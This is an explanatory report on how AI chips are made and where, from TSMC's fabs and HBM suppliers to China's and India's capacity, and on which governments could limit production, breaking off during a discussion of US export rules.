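# Limiting the manufacture of AI chips: why governments find it hard, and the case for an international summit

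## How AI chips are made, and what a limit on making them would mean

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. The amount of computing power, or "compute", that a company assembles this way strongly affects how capable an AI system it can train and how many people it can serve with that system. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

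Nearly all of those chips passed through the factories of one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which relies on memory from three firms and printing machines from one. Because the supply chain depends on so few companies, some researchers and campaigners have asked whether governments could limit how many AI chips the world makes. Most countries have no such factory, and the governments of the few that do have strong reasons to keep it running.

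### One chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that first shipped at the end of 2024, is a convenient example. Nvidia has started shipping Blackwell's successor, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by July 2026, so Blackwell is still the latest generation with a sales record to examine.

Nvidia designs its chips but does not run the factories that make them. AMD, Google and Amazon work the same way, and Google and Amazon also use outside design partners such as Broadcom and Marvell. Design is probably the longest stage, and the hardest to time from outside. According to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, TSMC's customers engage with it up to three years ahead, which presumably includes booking factory capacity as well as design work.

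TSMC then makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Its factories, or fabs, start with wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern and add new material. They repeat this cycle, layer by layer, until the wafer carries dozens of identical circuits. Each generation of this technology is called a process node. Nodes are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, though the number is now more a label than a measurement. The B200 uses TSMC's "4NP" node, which belongs to its 5 nm family. Patterns this fine require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Samsung and Intel also run advanced fabs, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates that TSMC has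 about 90 per cent of world capacity at 5 nm and below. A wafer spends months in the fab. The same page assumes that about ten more weeks pass between the finished wafer and the shipped chip, with a plausible range of eight to fourteen.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of several memory dies that sits right beside the logic die. Without it, the processor would be idle much of the time for lack of data. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288, compared with 80 on the older H100. Packaging can't begin until the memory arrives, so the memory is needed at least eight weeks before the chip ships.

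Testing the finished wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks. The good dies then go through advanced packaging, which joins them with memory. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), places two logic dies and their memory stacks side by side on a thin wiring layer, the interposer, and mounts the assembly on a base. Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. A package that fails its test is an expensive loss, because its dies and memory can't be recovered.

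Once packaged, a chip works, but contractors must still build it into a board and server before it can be used. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that Nvidia names in its annual report. Cloud and AI companies then install the servers in data centres. How long installation takes depends mostly on the building and its electricity supply. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts, and if the grid cannot supply enough power, finished chips stay in a warehouse.

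### Why a fab takes years and tens of billions of dollars

In April 2026 TSMC's head, C.C. Wei, responded to Elon Musk's plan to build his own chip factories by saying there was no shortcut. Focus Taiwan reports that Wei estimated two to three years to build a factory and another one to two to reach mass production. On that estimate, a company that broke ground at the end of 2026 could expect volume output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

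Part of the cost and delay comes from the production floor, which has to be almost free of dust, and from the tools, which are among the most complicated machines sold. One EUV machine weighs 165 tons. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a campaign group's guide to the supply chain, prices a lithography machine at $200 million and a modern fab at $10–20 billion. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) gives a looser figure of tens of billions. techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reported that TSMC expected to invest close to $56 billion across all its plants in 2026.

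Chipmaking also takes know-how that money cannot buy. Once the tools are in place, engineers have to tune the process until the yield, the share of dies on each wafer that work, is high enough. A wafer costs the same to process whether 40 or 70 per cent of its dies work, so a newcomer with a complete fab but poor yields can still lose money on every chip. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* treats this know-how as a separate barrier because other firms find it so hard to copy.

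Packaging lines grow much faster than fabs. According to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Analysts expect it to reach 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026.

### From wafers to computing power

Anyone who wants to limit the production of AI chips has to choose whether to count wafers, dies, chips or computing capacity, and these units do not convert neatly into one another.

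It starts with 30,000 wafers a month. That is close to real use in 2025: Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.4 million TSMC wafers at 3 and 5 nm for the year, and the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about a tenth of them. Suppose that every one of these wafers carried B200 dies, which measure about 800 mm² each. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

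$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

where $A$ is the area of the die and $d$ the usable diameter, here 294 mm after a 3 mm loss all round the edge. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die and gives 85. The second takes away the incomplete dies around the rim, about 23.

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 30,000 | Assumed, near actual use in 2025 |
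| Whole dies per wafer | 62 | Calculated from the formula |
| Die yield | 60% | Assumed; Epoch AI's central value, range 40–70% |
| Usable dies per wafer | 37 | Calculated |
| Dies per chip | 2 | B200 design |
| Packaging yield | 80% | Assumed; midpoint of Epoch AI's range, 65–95% |
| Finished chips per wafer | about 15 | Calculated |
| Chips a year | about 5.4 million | Calculated |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 2.5 | Assumed |
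| H100-equivalents a year | about 13 million | Calculated |

The H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different kinds of chips by comparing each with one Nvidia H100. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* explains that the comparison usually uses the peak rate at which a chip performs 8-bit operations. The figure of 2.5 in the table is a stand-in taken from Google's chips, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents.

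The result is roughly right. Voronoi's figures imply that the main designers together shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, a pace of 18 million a year, and fewer in earlier quarters. The match is only rough because the real wafers carried many kinds of chip. The result will also go out of date quickly, because the computing power that designers sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

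The number of chips depends heavily on yield. The same 30,000 wafers a month give 2.9 million chips a year if both yields are at the bottom of their ranges, and 7.4 million if both are at the top. An inspector who counted only wafers could therefore misjudge the number of chips by a factor of two and a half.

AI chips take up a much larger share of the world's HBM than of its advanced logic. At Epoch AI's central price of $15 a gigabyte, and with an allowance for failed packages, the chips in the example would need about $19 billion of HBM a year. The whole HBM market in 2025 came to about $35 billion. So chips made with a tenth of TSMC's most advanced logic output would use more than half of the world's HBM, even before the switch to chips with larger memories. The actual gap in 2025 was wider. Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers accounted for about 90 per cent of the HBM market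 by value and 87 per cent of CoWoS capacity, but only 10 per cent of the advanced logic. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four together.

Packaging and memory therefore held back output in 2025, as Epoch AI concluded, with the main bottleneck shifting from packaging to memory during the year. CoWoS packaging was nearly sold out around the start of the year, then eased as TSMC added lines. HBM supply tightened, and by the fourth quarter the four designers were taking 97 per cent of it. A limit on HBM or CoWoS would fall mostly on AI chips, because those lines already serve them almost exclusively, whereas a limit on advanced logic wafers would fall mostly on phones and other products unless it distinguished them from AI chips.

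### What "limiting AI hardware" can mean

Most chip policy aims at getting more chips. People who want the world to make fewer worry about what more capable AI systems might do. PauseAI wants an international ban on building superintelligent AI, which it believes would put every life on earth at risk. It sees the chip supply as a way to enforce a ban, since frontier training runs need hardware in quantities that are hard to hide. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give a more general reason to look at hardware: data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that officials can detect, count and withhold, and few companies make them. They do not propose a ban. Proposals to limit AI hardware cover four different measures, and people who share the same worry often have different ones in mind.

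A production cap limits what factories may make in a year. Only a government with authority over the fabs, the memory plants or the packaging lines can impose one, and the companies then have to turn orders away. A government with no such plants can only bargain or apply pressure. The cap's unit matters because chips differ widely in computing power. In Epoch AI's sales data, an Nvidia A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, the H20 that Nvidia designed for China as 0.15, and AMD's MI300X as 1.3. If the cap counted chips, designers would respond by making each one more powerful, as they already do. Performance per chip has risen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, and in the third quarter of 2026 the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped grew by 65 per cent while their total computing power doubled.

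A cap in H100-equivalents closes most of that gap, but not all of it, because peak 8-bit arithmetic is only one measure of a chip's usefulness. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A cap also doesn't cover chips that already exist. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025.

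Governments could instead limit fabs and equipment, which would restrict future capacity rather than current output. The state where a fab would be built can refuse a permit or a subsidy, and the state where the toolmaker is based can refuse an export licence, which gives the Dutch government a special position because of ASML. Such a limit would act slowly, because existing fabs would keep running and new ones take three to five years to add meaningful output. If it covered only logic fabs, TSMC could still multiply its output of AI chips by moving wafers over from phone chips, since AI chips take only a tenth of advanced logic. An effective freeze would therefore also have to cover HBM plants and packaging lines. Ten times the wafers in the example above would need about $190 billion of HBM a year at the same price, more than five times the 2025 market. The advantage of this kind of limit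 is that it lasts longer, because a leading chip drops out of frontier training after about four years, while a fab goes on producing new ones.

An export control restricts who may buy a product. The exporting government sets the rule, and its customs officers and the sellers carry it out. The total that factories make need not fall. For example, Chinese companies stockpiled HBM just before US controls took effect in December 2024 and bought far less afterwards. According to Epoch AI, much of the supply this freed went to US chip designers, and the HBM market as a whole nearly doubled in value in 2025. When demand exceeds supply, a control of this kind mainly changes where the product goes. Controls on equipment can also limit production, because a country that is refused an EUV machine is restricted in what it can make.

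Limits on use leave manufacturing alone. They depend on governments with authority over data centres, cloud companies and AI developers, which are often not the governments with fabs. Several governments already attach duties to models whose training exceeds a set amount of compute. Sastry and colleagues describe stronger options, though they don't all agree on which are desirable: compulsory reports on the compute used in training runs, physical limits on the links between chips so that nobody can join too many into one system, and locks that allow a risky training run only when several parties consent. Chip designers would have to build some of these into the hardware. Unlike a production cap, rules on use can cover the millions of chips already installed. But if a government drops the rule or an operator gets round it, the chips' full capacity is available at once. Under a production cap,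 the missing chips would first have to be fabricated and packaged, which takes months.

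## Where advanced chips are made: Taiwan, the United States, China and India

A government can order a factory to make fewer chips only if the factory is in its territory, or if companies there supply something the factory needs. At the end of 2026, Taiwan leads in two of the hardest steps, making the logic dies and packaging them. The United States designs most of the world's AI chips and has begun to make some of the silicon. China makes fewer and weaker chips for its own use, and India makes no AI chips. South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan supply memory, machines and materials that the others can't replace within a few years.

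### Taiwan

TSMC's factories could process the equivalent of more than 17 million 300 mm wafers in 2025, according to its report on that year. Its four largest fabs are all in Taiwan. Abroad, it has 300 mm fabs in Nanjing, Arizona and Kumamoto, Japan. Of these, only the Arizona site makes chips at 5 nm or below.

Very little of TSMC's capacity goes into AI chips. Epoch AI counted 3.4 million wafers at 3 and 5 nm for 2025, a fifth of the company's total capacity. The four big US designers of AI chips took a tenth of those wafers, or about 2 per cent of the total. But the newest nodes bring in a much larger share of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, processes at 5 nm and below accounted for 66 per cent of wafer revenue, with 33 per cent from 5 nm, 30 from 3 nm and 3 from the new 2 nm node, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By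 coincidence, TSMC's "high-performance computing" category also accounted for 66 per cent of revenue that quarter, but it includes PCs, game consoles and base stations as well as AI chips.

Published figures for TSMC's market share range from 40 to 90 per cent because they are shares of different totals. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC puts its own 2025 share at 40 per cent of a wider market that includes packaging, testing and companies that make their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent of capacity at 5 nm and below. This is the relevant figure for a limit on AI chips, because nearly all current AI chips from outside China are made at those nodes.

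TSMC's closest competitors are far behind. Samsung's contract chipmaking brought in $12.63 billion in 2025, against TSMC's $122.54 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Samsung's share works out at about 7 per cent of the market. China's SMIC came third with 5.3 per cent, according to OCAC News's report of the same TrendForce data.

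TSMC starts production on its newest processes in Taiwan. Mass production at 2 nm began there in the last quarter of 2025, and the company was building several 2 nm fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. The next full node, A14, is due to enter volume production in 2028. In July 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts that the company was building 13 fabs for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan over the next several years. It is also converting 5 nm tools there to 3 nm work, which adds capacity without a new building. Wei said that developing a node like A14, building the capacity and reaching volume production takes five to seven years. He has an interest in making TSMC sound hard to copy, but Samsung's and Intel's long attempts to catch up support his estimate.

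Packaging is at least as concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, write in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that no alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging has comparable scale or yield. New packaging lines eased the shortage during 2025, but by July 2026, Wei said, capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors who could take some of the work. That month TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 10 to 20 per cent (roughly $6–13 billion) set aside for packaging, testing, mask making and similar work.

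Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), a German trade report that relies on Taiwan's Commercial Times, forecasts that fabs abroad will hold about 20 per cent of TSMC's total capacity by 2028, and that US fabs will hold about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nm and below by 2030. These forecasts are second-hand, and TSMC adjusts its building plans to demand. Even if they are right, about four-fifths of the company's capacity will still be in Taiwan in 2028. Electricity may limit TSMC's growth in Taiwan more than any policy does. In January 2026 Wei said he was concerned about whether the island's power supply would keep up with TSMC's expansion, and the economics ministry replied that there was no need to worry.

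### The United States

US companies dominate chip design. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are American, as are the design partners Broadcom and Marvell. So are Synopsys and Cadence, whose software nearly every chip designer uses. Customers headquartered in North America provided 75 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and Chinese customers provided 9 per cent.

Manufacturing at the advanced nodes that AI chips need is a newer business for the United States. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and the first fab began volume production at 4 nm in the last quarter of 2024. Blackwell chips use the same family of nodes, so the fab can make current AI dies. On 15 October 2026, Wei said the second fab was complete and workers were installing its machines, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. The second fab should start volume production at 3 nm in the third quarter of 2027,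 nearly five years after TSMC did so in Taiwan.

Machines were due to start arriving at TSMC's third Arizona fab in September 2027, and the fourth was at the site preparation stage in July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC scheduled the groundbreaking for a fifth phase for 4 December, according to *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (EconoTimes, 2026). But Hartware reports that TSMC now needs four or five quarters to build an overseas fab, down from about six, and the second Arizona fab is running about a year ahead of its original date.

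The sums that politicians quote are a much weaker guide to capacity than these dates. TSMC announced the Arizona project with a budget of $12 billion, then raised it to $65 billion by April 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists 12 fabs and packaging plants in the full plan. At the December ceremony Wei added another $100 billion, for a potential total of $365 billion, according to Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026). EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reported that formal statements from TSMC and the US government still listed $265 billion that day. None of this money comes with a timetable. When analysts asked in July for the schedule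 of the $100 billion added that month, Wei said that TSMC had a plan but no firm dates, and that the pace would depend on the market.

TSMC doesn't publish how many wafers the first fab makes, but its supply to Apple allows a rough estimate. The fab is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If each chip measures about 100 mm², typical of a phone processor, and 85 per cent of them work, a wafer would yield roughly 520 good chips and Apple's order would take about 16,000 wafers a month. The order would take fewer wafers if some of the chips are smaller ones for watches. TSMC used an average of about 280,000 wafers a month at 3 and 5 nm in 2025, so 16,000 would be about 6 per cent of the total. The fab also serves Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm, according to The Korea Times' *Trump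 heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026), but phone chips evidently take up a good part of its capacity.

Intel is the only US-owned company with leading-edge logic fabs. In 2025 it began volume production in Arizona on its 18A process, which it places in the 2 nm class, mainly for its own PC and server processors. It has had trouble winning large outside orders. Its packaging may matter for AI chips sooner than its logic does, because a designer can have TSMC make the dies and Intel package them. In July, an analyst told Wei that customers were showing more interest in EMIB-T, Intel's rival to CoWoS, and Wei said he welcomed the competition.

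Samsung has made older chips in Austin, Texas, for decades and is equipping a newer fab in Taylor, in the same state, to make 2 nm chips. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla, which plans to have Samsung make its AI6 chip in Taylor. Tesla wants the chip for cars, robots and training AI models, so Taylor could become a second US source of AI chips.

AI dies made in Arizona still depend on Asia to become usable chips. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit for its first Arizona packaging plant, so AI dies that need CoWoS must be shipped to Taiwan. The memory packaged beside them also comes from Asia. Micron is American, but it makes its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan, and SK Hynix doesn't expect to open its HBM packaging plant in Indiana until 2028. The base the package sits on usually comes from Japan or Taiwan. If production in Taiwan stopped in the next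 year or two, almost nobody could package the AI dies made in Arizona.

### China

SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, produces many wafers but few advanced ones. It shipped the equivalent of 2.9 million 200 mm wafers in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). That equals about 430,000 wafers a month at 300 mm, or some 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity. Only about 20,000 of those wafers a month are at 7 nm, and most of them reportedly go to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. So roughly one SMIC wafer in twenty uses a process suitable for modern AI chips. The gap in advanced production also shows in prices, with TSMC earning around four times as much per wafer as SMIC.

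SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class logic. It does this without EUV machines, using older deep-ultraviolet machines, mostly ASML's, to expose the finest layers several times, which takes longer and increases the risk of defects. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, the newest version of SMIC's process. N+3 packs transistors more densely than earlier versions, but the chip is still much less efficient than foreign rivals. A data centre using less efficient chips needs more electricity for the same work, which matters less in a country with plenty of power.

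Chinese companies want much more of this capacity than exists. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that fifteen AI chip designers are competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class lines, and describes manufacturing as a more immediate constraint than design. A Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives in June 2026, cited by Tom's Hardware, found that their firms planned to spend 46 per cent of their AI accelerator budgets on domestic chips over the next year, up from 30 per cent.

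However, SMIC's record results are weak evidence about its AI chip production. Revenue was $3.01 billion in the second quarter. It rose to $3.19 billion in the third, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state-run Global Times. But co-CEO Zhao Haijun said the second-quarter surge came mostly from chips other than processors, such as the power-management parts that AI servers need. SMIC can make those on mature nodes.

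China aims to raise its output of advanced wafers from fewer than 20,000 to 100,000 within one to two years, and to add another 500,000 by 2030, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). These figures are presumably monthly, and "advanced" here means chips at a 7 nm or 5 nm level of performance. Hua Hong and several firms linked to Huawei are supposed to contribute.

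SMIC's recent rate of expansion makes these targets look hard to reach. The company added 50,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2025 and planned to add another 40,000 in 2026, across all nodes, according to MForum.ru's *SMIC продолжит наращивать мощности по производству полупроводников на кремниевых пластинах* (2026), a Russian trade report based on Reuters. At that pace, SMIC could add the first target's 80,000 wafers a month in two years only if nearly all the new capacity were advanced. The second target exceeds SMIC's total present output and would take the company about eleven years at the same pace. Other Chinese firms can shorten that, but they have almost no 7 nm capacity now.

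#### How many AI chips China makes

Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes the number of AI chips it makes, but the wafer count gives a rough range, assuming 20,000 wafers a month, two dies of 800 mm² per chip and 80 per cent packaging yield, as in the B200 example. The two uncertain inputs are the share of wafers that carries AI chips rather than phone processors and the share of dies that work.

| | Low case | High case |
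|---|---|---|
| 7 nm-class wafers a year | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Share used for AI chips (assumed) | 25% | 75% |
| Die yield (assumed) | 20% | 50% |
| Good dies a year | about 740,000 | about 5.6 million |
| Finished chips a year | about 300,000 | about 2.2 million |

Public estimates vary almost as widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the senior US official for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. It later reported that Cambricon, the best-known independent Chinese chip designer, planned 500,000 accelerators for the same year. Kessler had reason to give a low figure because he was defending the effect of US policy, and the companies had reason to give high ones because they were setting targets.

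Cambricon's accounts suggest that it has fallen short of its plan. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 6 billion yuan, about $890 million. If it had sold 250,000 accelerators in those six months, half the yearly plan, the average price would have been around $3,600, which is implausibly low for a large chip with its own stack of fast memory. Cambricon may have delivered more in the second half, and some of the planned chips were cheaper models. Even so, its sales growth of 108 per cent over a year earlier, though strong, looks more consistent with tens of thousands of high-end chips than hundreds of thousands.

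Even if both companies had fully met their plans, their combined output would have been small by world standards. If each chip equals 0.8 of an H100, which probably overstates the performance of Cambricon's chips, 1.1 million chips would equal about 0.9 million H100s. At the end of 2025, the main designers outside China were already selling chips at a rate of 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Chinese production was therefore at most 5 per cent of that rate, which has risen since.

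The high case in the table is also hard to reconcile with the number of chips in China. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count, by owner and regardless of make, that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to China. Output of 2.2 million chips would have doubled that stock in about six months, and the increase would probably have been visible in Chinese cloud companies' spending.

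#### Memory and lithography

Memory may limit Chinese output more than logic does. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and until recently Chinese firms depended on foreign HBM, much of it stockpiled before the US controls of December 2024. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary DRAM, is trying to produce a domestic replacement. In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT might make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips of this type. Huawei announced the same month that its next Ascend chips would use HBM of its own design, but did not name the manufacturer. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is anywhere near right, memory will keep Chinese output close to the low case, however many logic wafers SMIC can process.

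Chinese progress on lithography is harder to judge because so much of it is secret. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment sells domestic machines for older nodes, and in 2025 SMIC was testing a more advanced deep-ultraviolet machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. People familiar with a state-backed project told journalists in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's goal was working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers began volume production with the technology in 2019. Chinese engineers will probably need less time, because they know the method works and some of them once worked at ASML. After building a prototype, they still have to get a machine to run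 day after day at a tolerable yield.

### India

India has a large semiconductor programme but so far plays no part in making AI chips. The biggest project is a fab that Tata Electronics is building at Dholera in Gujarat with technology from Powerchip, a Taiwanese company. The government approved it in February 2024. It is due to process 50,000 wafers a month at nodes from 28 to 110 nm, for products such as power-management chips, display drivers and microcontrollers. TSMC began volume production at 28 nm, the most advanced of these nodes, in 2011. The fab as planned could not make competitive AI processors, which need different machines and a different process.

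Most of the other approved projects are packaging and test plants, which receive finished wafers or dies from abroad:

| Project | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tata and Powerchip, Dholera | Mature-node fab, 28 nm and older | Under construction in early 2026 |
| Micron, Sanand | Assembly and test of ordinary memory | Opened in February 2026 |
| Tata, Jagiroad in Assam | Packaging and test | Under construction in early 2026 |
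| CG Power and Renesas, Sanand | Packaging and test | Pilot line opened in August 2025 |
| Kaynes, Sanand | Packaging and test | First shipments in late 2025 |
| HCL and Foxconn, Jewar | Packaging of display-driver chips | Approved in May 2025 |

Micron's plant in India assembles and tests memory from wafers that Micron makes elsewhere. It does not stack HBM, so it is not part of the AI supply chain, even though Micron is one of the three HBM makers. India's strength is its engineers. A large share of the world's chip designers work in Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Noida, many of them for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. If India closed those offices, new designs would be delayed, but chips already in production would be unaffected.

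### The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan

ASML assembles its EUV machines in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, and sold 44 of them in 2024. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany and the light source from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, so ASML depends on Germany and the United States for parts it couldn't quickly replace. If deliveries of the machines stopped, existing fabs could keep working for a while, but they would depend on spare parts and ASML's service engineers. New fabs would have no EUV machines to install. Demand is still rising. An analyst on TSMC's July call noted that ASML had announced the day before that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028.

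South Korea has the strongest position in memory. SK Hynix and Samsung together had about four-fifths of the HBM market in 2025, and SK Hynix alone had more than half. Micron, the third supplier, could not come close to making up the shortfall if Korean deliveries stopped. Scarcity has made the business very profitable. Wei told analysts in July that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86 per cent, compared with TSMC's 67.7 per cent.

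South Korea is also the only country with a single company, Samsung, that makes both advanced logic chips and HBM and packages them together. Samsung's logic business is small and has struggled with yields, so it could not replace TSMC soon. But if Taiwan limited production and South Korea did not, chip designers would have an obvious alternative in Samsung's South Korean fabs, and another in its Texas fab.

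Japanese firms are less visible because they sell to other manufacturers. They make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for wafers. Photoresist spoils within months, so fabs can't stockpile it for years. Shin-Etsu and Sumco supply about half of the world's silicon wafers, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines used alongside EUV scanners to apply and develop the resist. Ajinomoto dominates the market for the insulating film in the base of the chip package.

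Japan is also returning to advanced manufacturing. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto makes mature chips, but its second will make 3 nm chips, with volume production due in 2028. Rapidus, a government-backed start-up on Hokkaido, produced its first trial 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. That date is somewhat doubtful because Rapidus has never mass-produced a chip.

### Which state could stop which step

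Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from this concentration that halting production of new AI chips is technically feasible. Neither their conclusion nor the table below accounts for legal and commercial obstacles. The table rates the effect of a country's plants stopping work on a given manufacturing step.

"Could stop" means most of the world's supply of frontier AI chips would end for years, until others built replacements. In the rows for machines, it means most expansion of capacity would end, but existing fabs would keep running for a time. "Could cut" means a serious but partial loss. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and several would change if the fabs now under construction in Arizona and Japan open on time.

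| Step | Taiwan | United States | South Korea | Japan | Netherlands | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | Minor | Could stop | Minor | Minor | Minor | For its own chips | Engineers for foreign firms |
| EUV machines | None | Could stop (light source) | None | Minor | Could stop (ASML) | Prototype only | None |
| Other fab machines | Minor | Could stop | Minor | Could stop | Could cut | Part of its own needs | None |
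| Silicon wafers and photoresist | Could cut | Minor | Could cut | Could stop | None | Part of its own needs | None |
| Logic dies at 5 nm and below | Could stop (TSMC) | Could cut | Could cut (Samsung) | None before 2027–28 | None | 7 nm-class, for its own chips | None; 28 nm fab planned |
| HBM | Could cut (Micron plant) | No volume output yet | Could stop | Could cut (Micron plant) | None | Early output, for its own chips | None |
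| Advanced packaging | Could stop (TSMC) | Minor until new plants open | Minor | Minor | None | For its own chips | Simpler packaging only |

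## What a government can do about factories in another country

A government can close a factory at home by withdrawing its permit, but the most it can do to a factory abroad is deny it something it needs, such as machines, spare parts, software or customers. The owner then decides whether to comply. The United States has pressured TSMC this way since 2020, but so far only to keep chips from particular buyers.

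### Orders to a country's own companies

The most direct tool is an order to companies at home. It takes effect at once, though factories would keep finishing wafers already in production for several months unless the order covered those too. A US order would cover little manufacturing, because the Arizona fabs make a small share of the world's advanced wafers, but it would cover most of the customers. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon order most of the world's AI chips, and Congress could limit how many they buy from any factory in the world. TSMC would receive smaller orders without having to obey a foreign law. However, designers in other countries could book the freed capacity.

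Even a domestic order can provoke a foreign government. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law, the Goods Availability Act, to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of them. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November.

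### The foreign direct product rule

US export controls ordinarily cover goods that leave the United States or contain enough American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with US technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rule, which exists in about a dozen versions. *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules* (2024), a BIS summary table, breaks each version into an input (US technology, or a plant built with it), an output (the foreign product) and a destination or user. The rule applies only when all three match.

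TSMC's break with Huawei in 2020 shows how this works. Huawei had been on the US Entity List since May 2019, so suppliers needed a licence to send it US goods. TSMC kept making processors for Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, because chips made in Taiwan had too little American content to need a licence. BIS closed that gap on 15 May 2020. According to the law firm Orrick's alert *Commerce Department Expands Export Controls Regarding Huawei* (2020), a chip made abroad now needed a licence if US technology had produced the plant or a major component of it and the chip itself was a product of Huawei's software or technology. HiSilicon's chips met both conditions because TSMC made them with American machines and HiSilicon had designed them.

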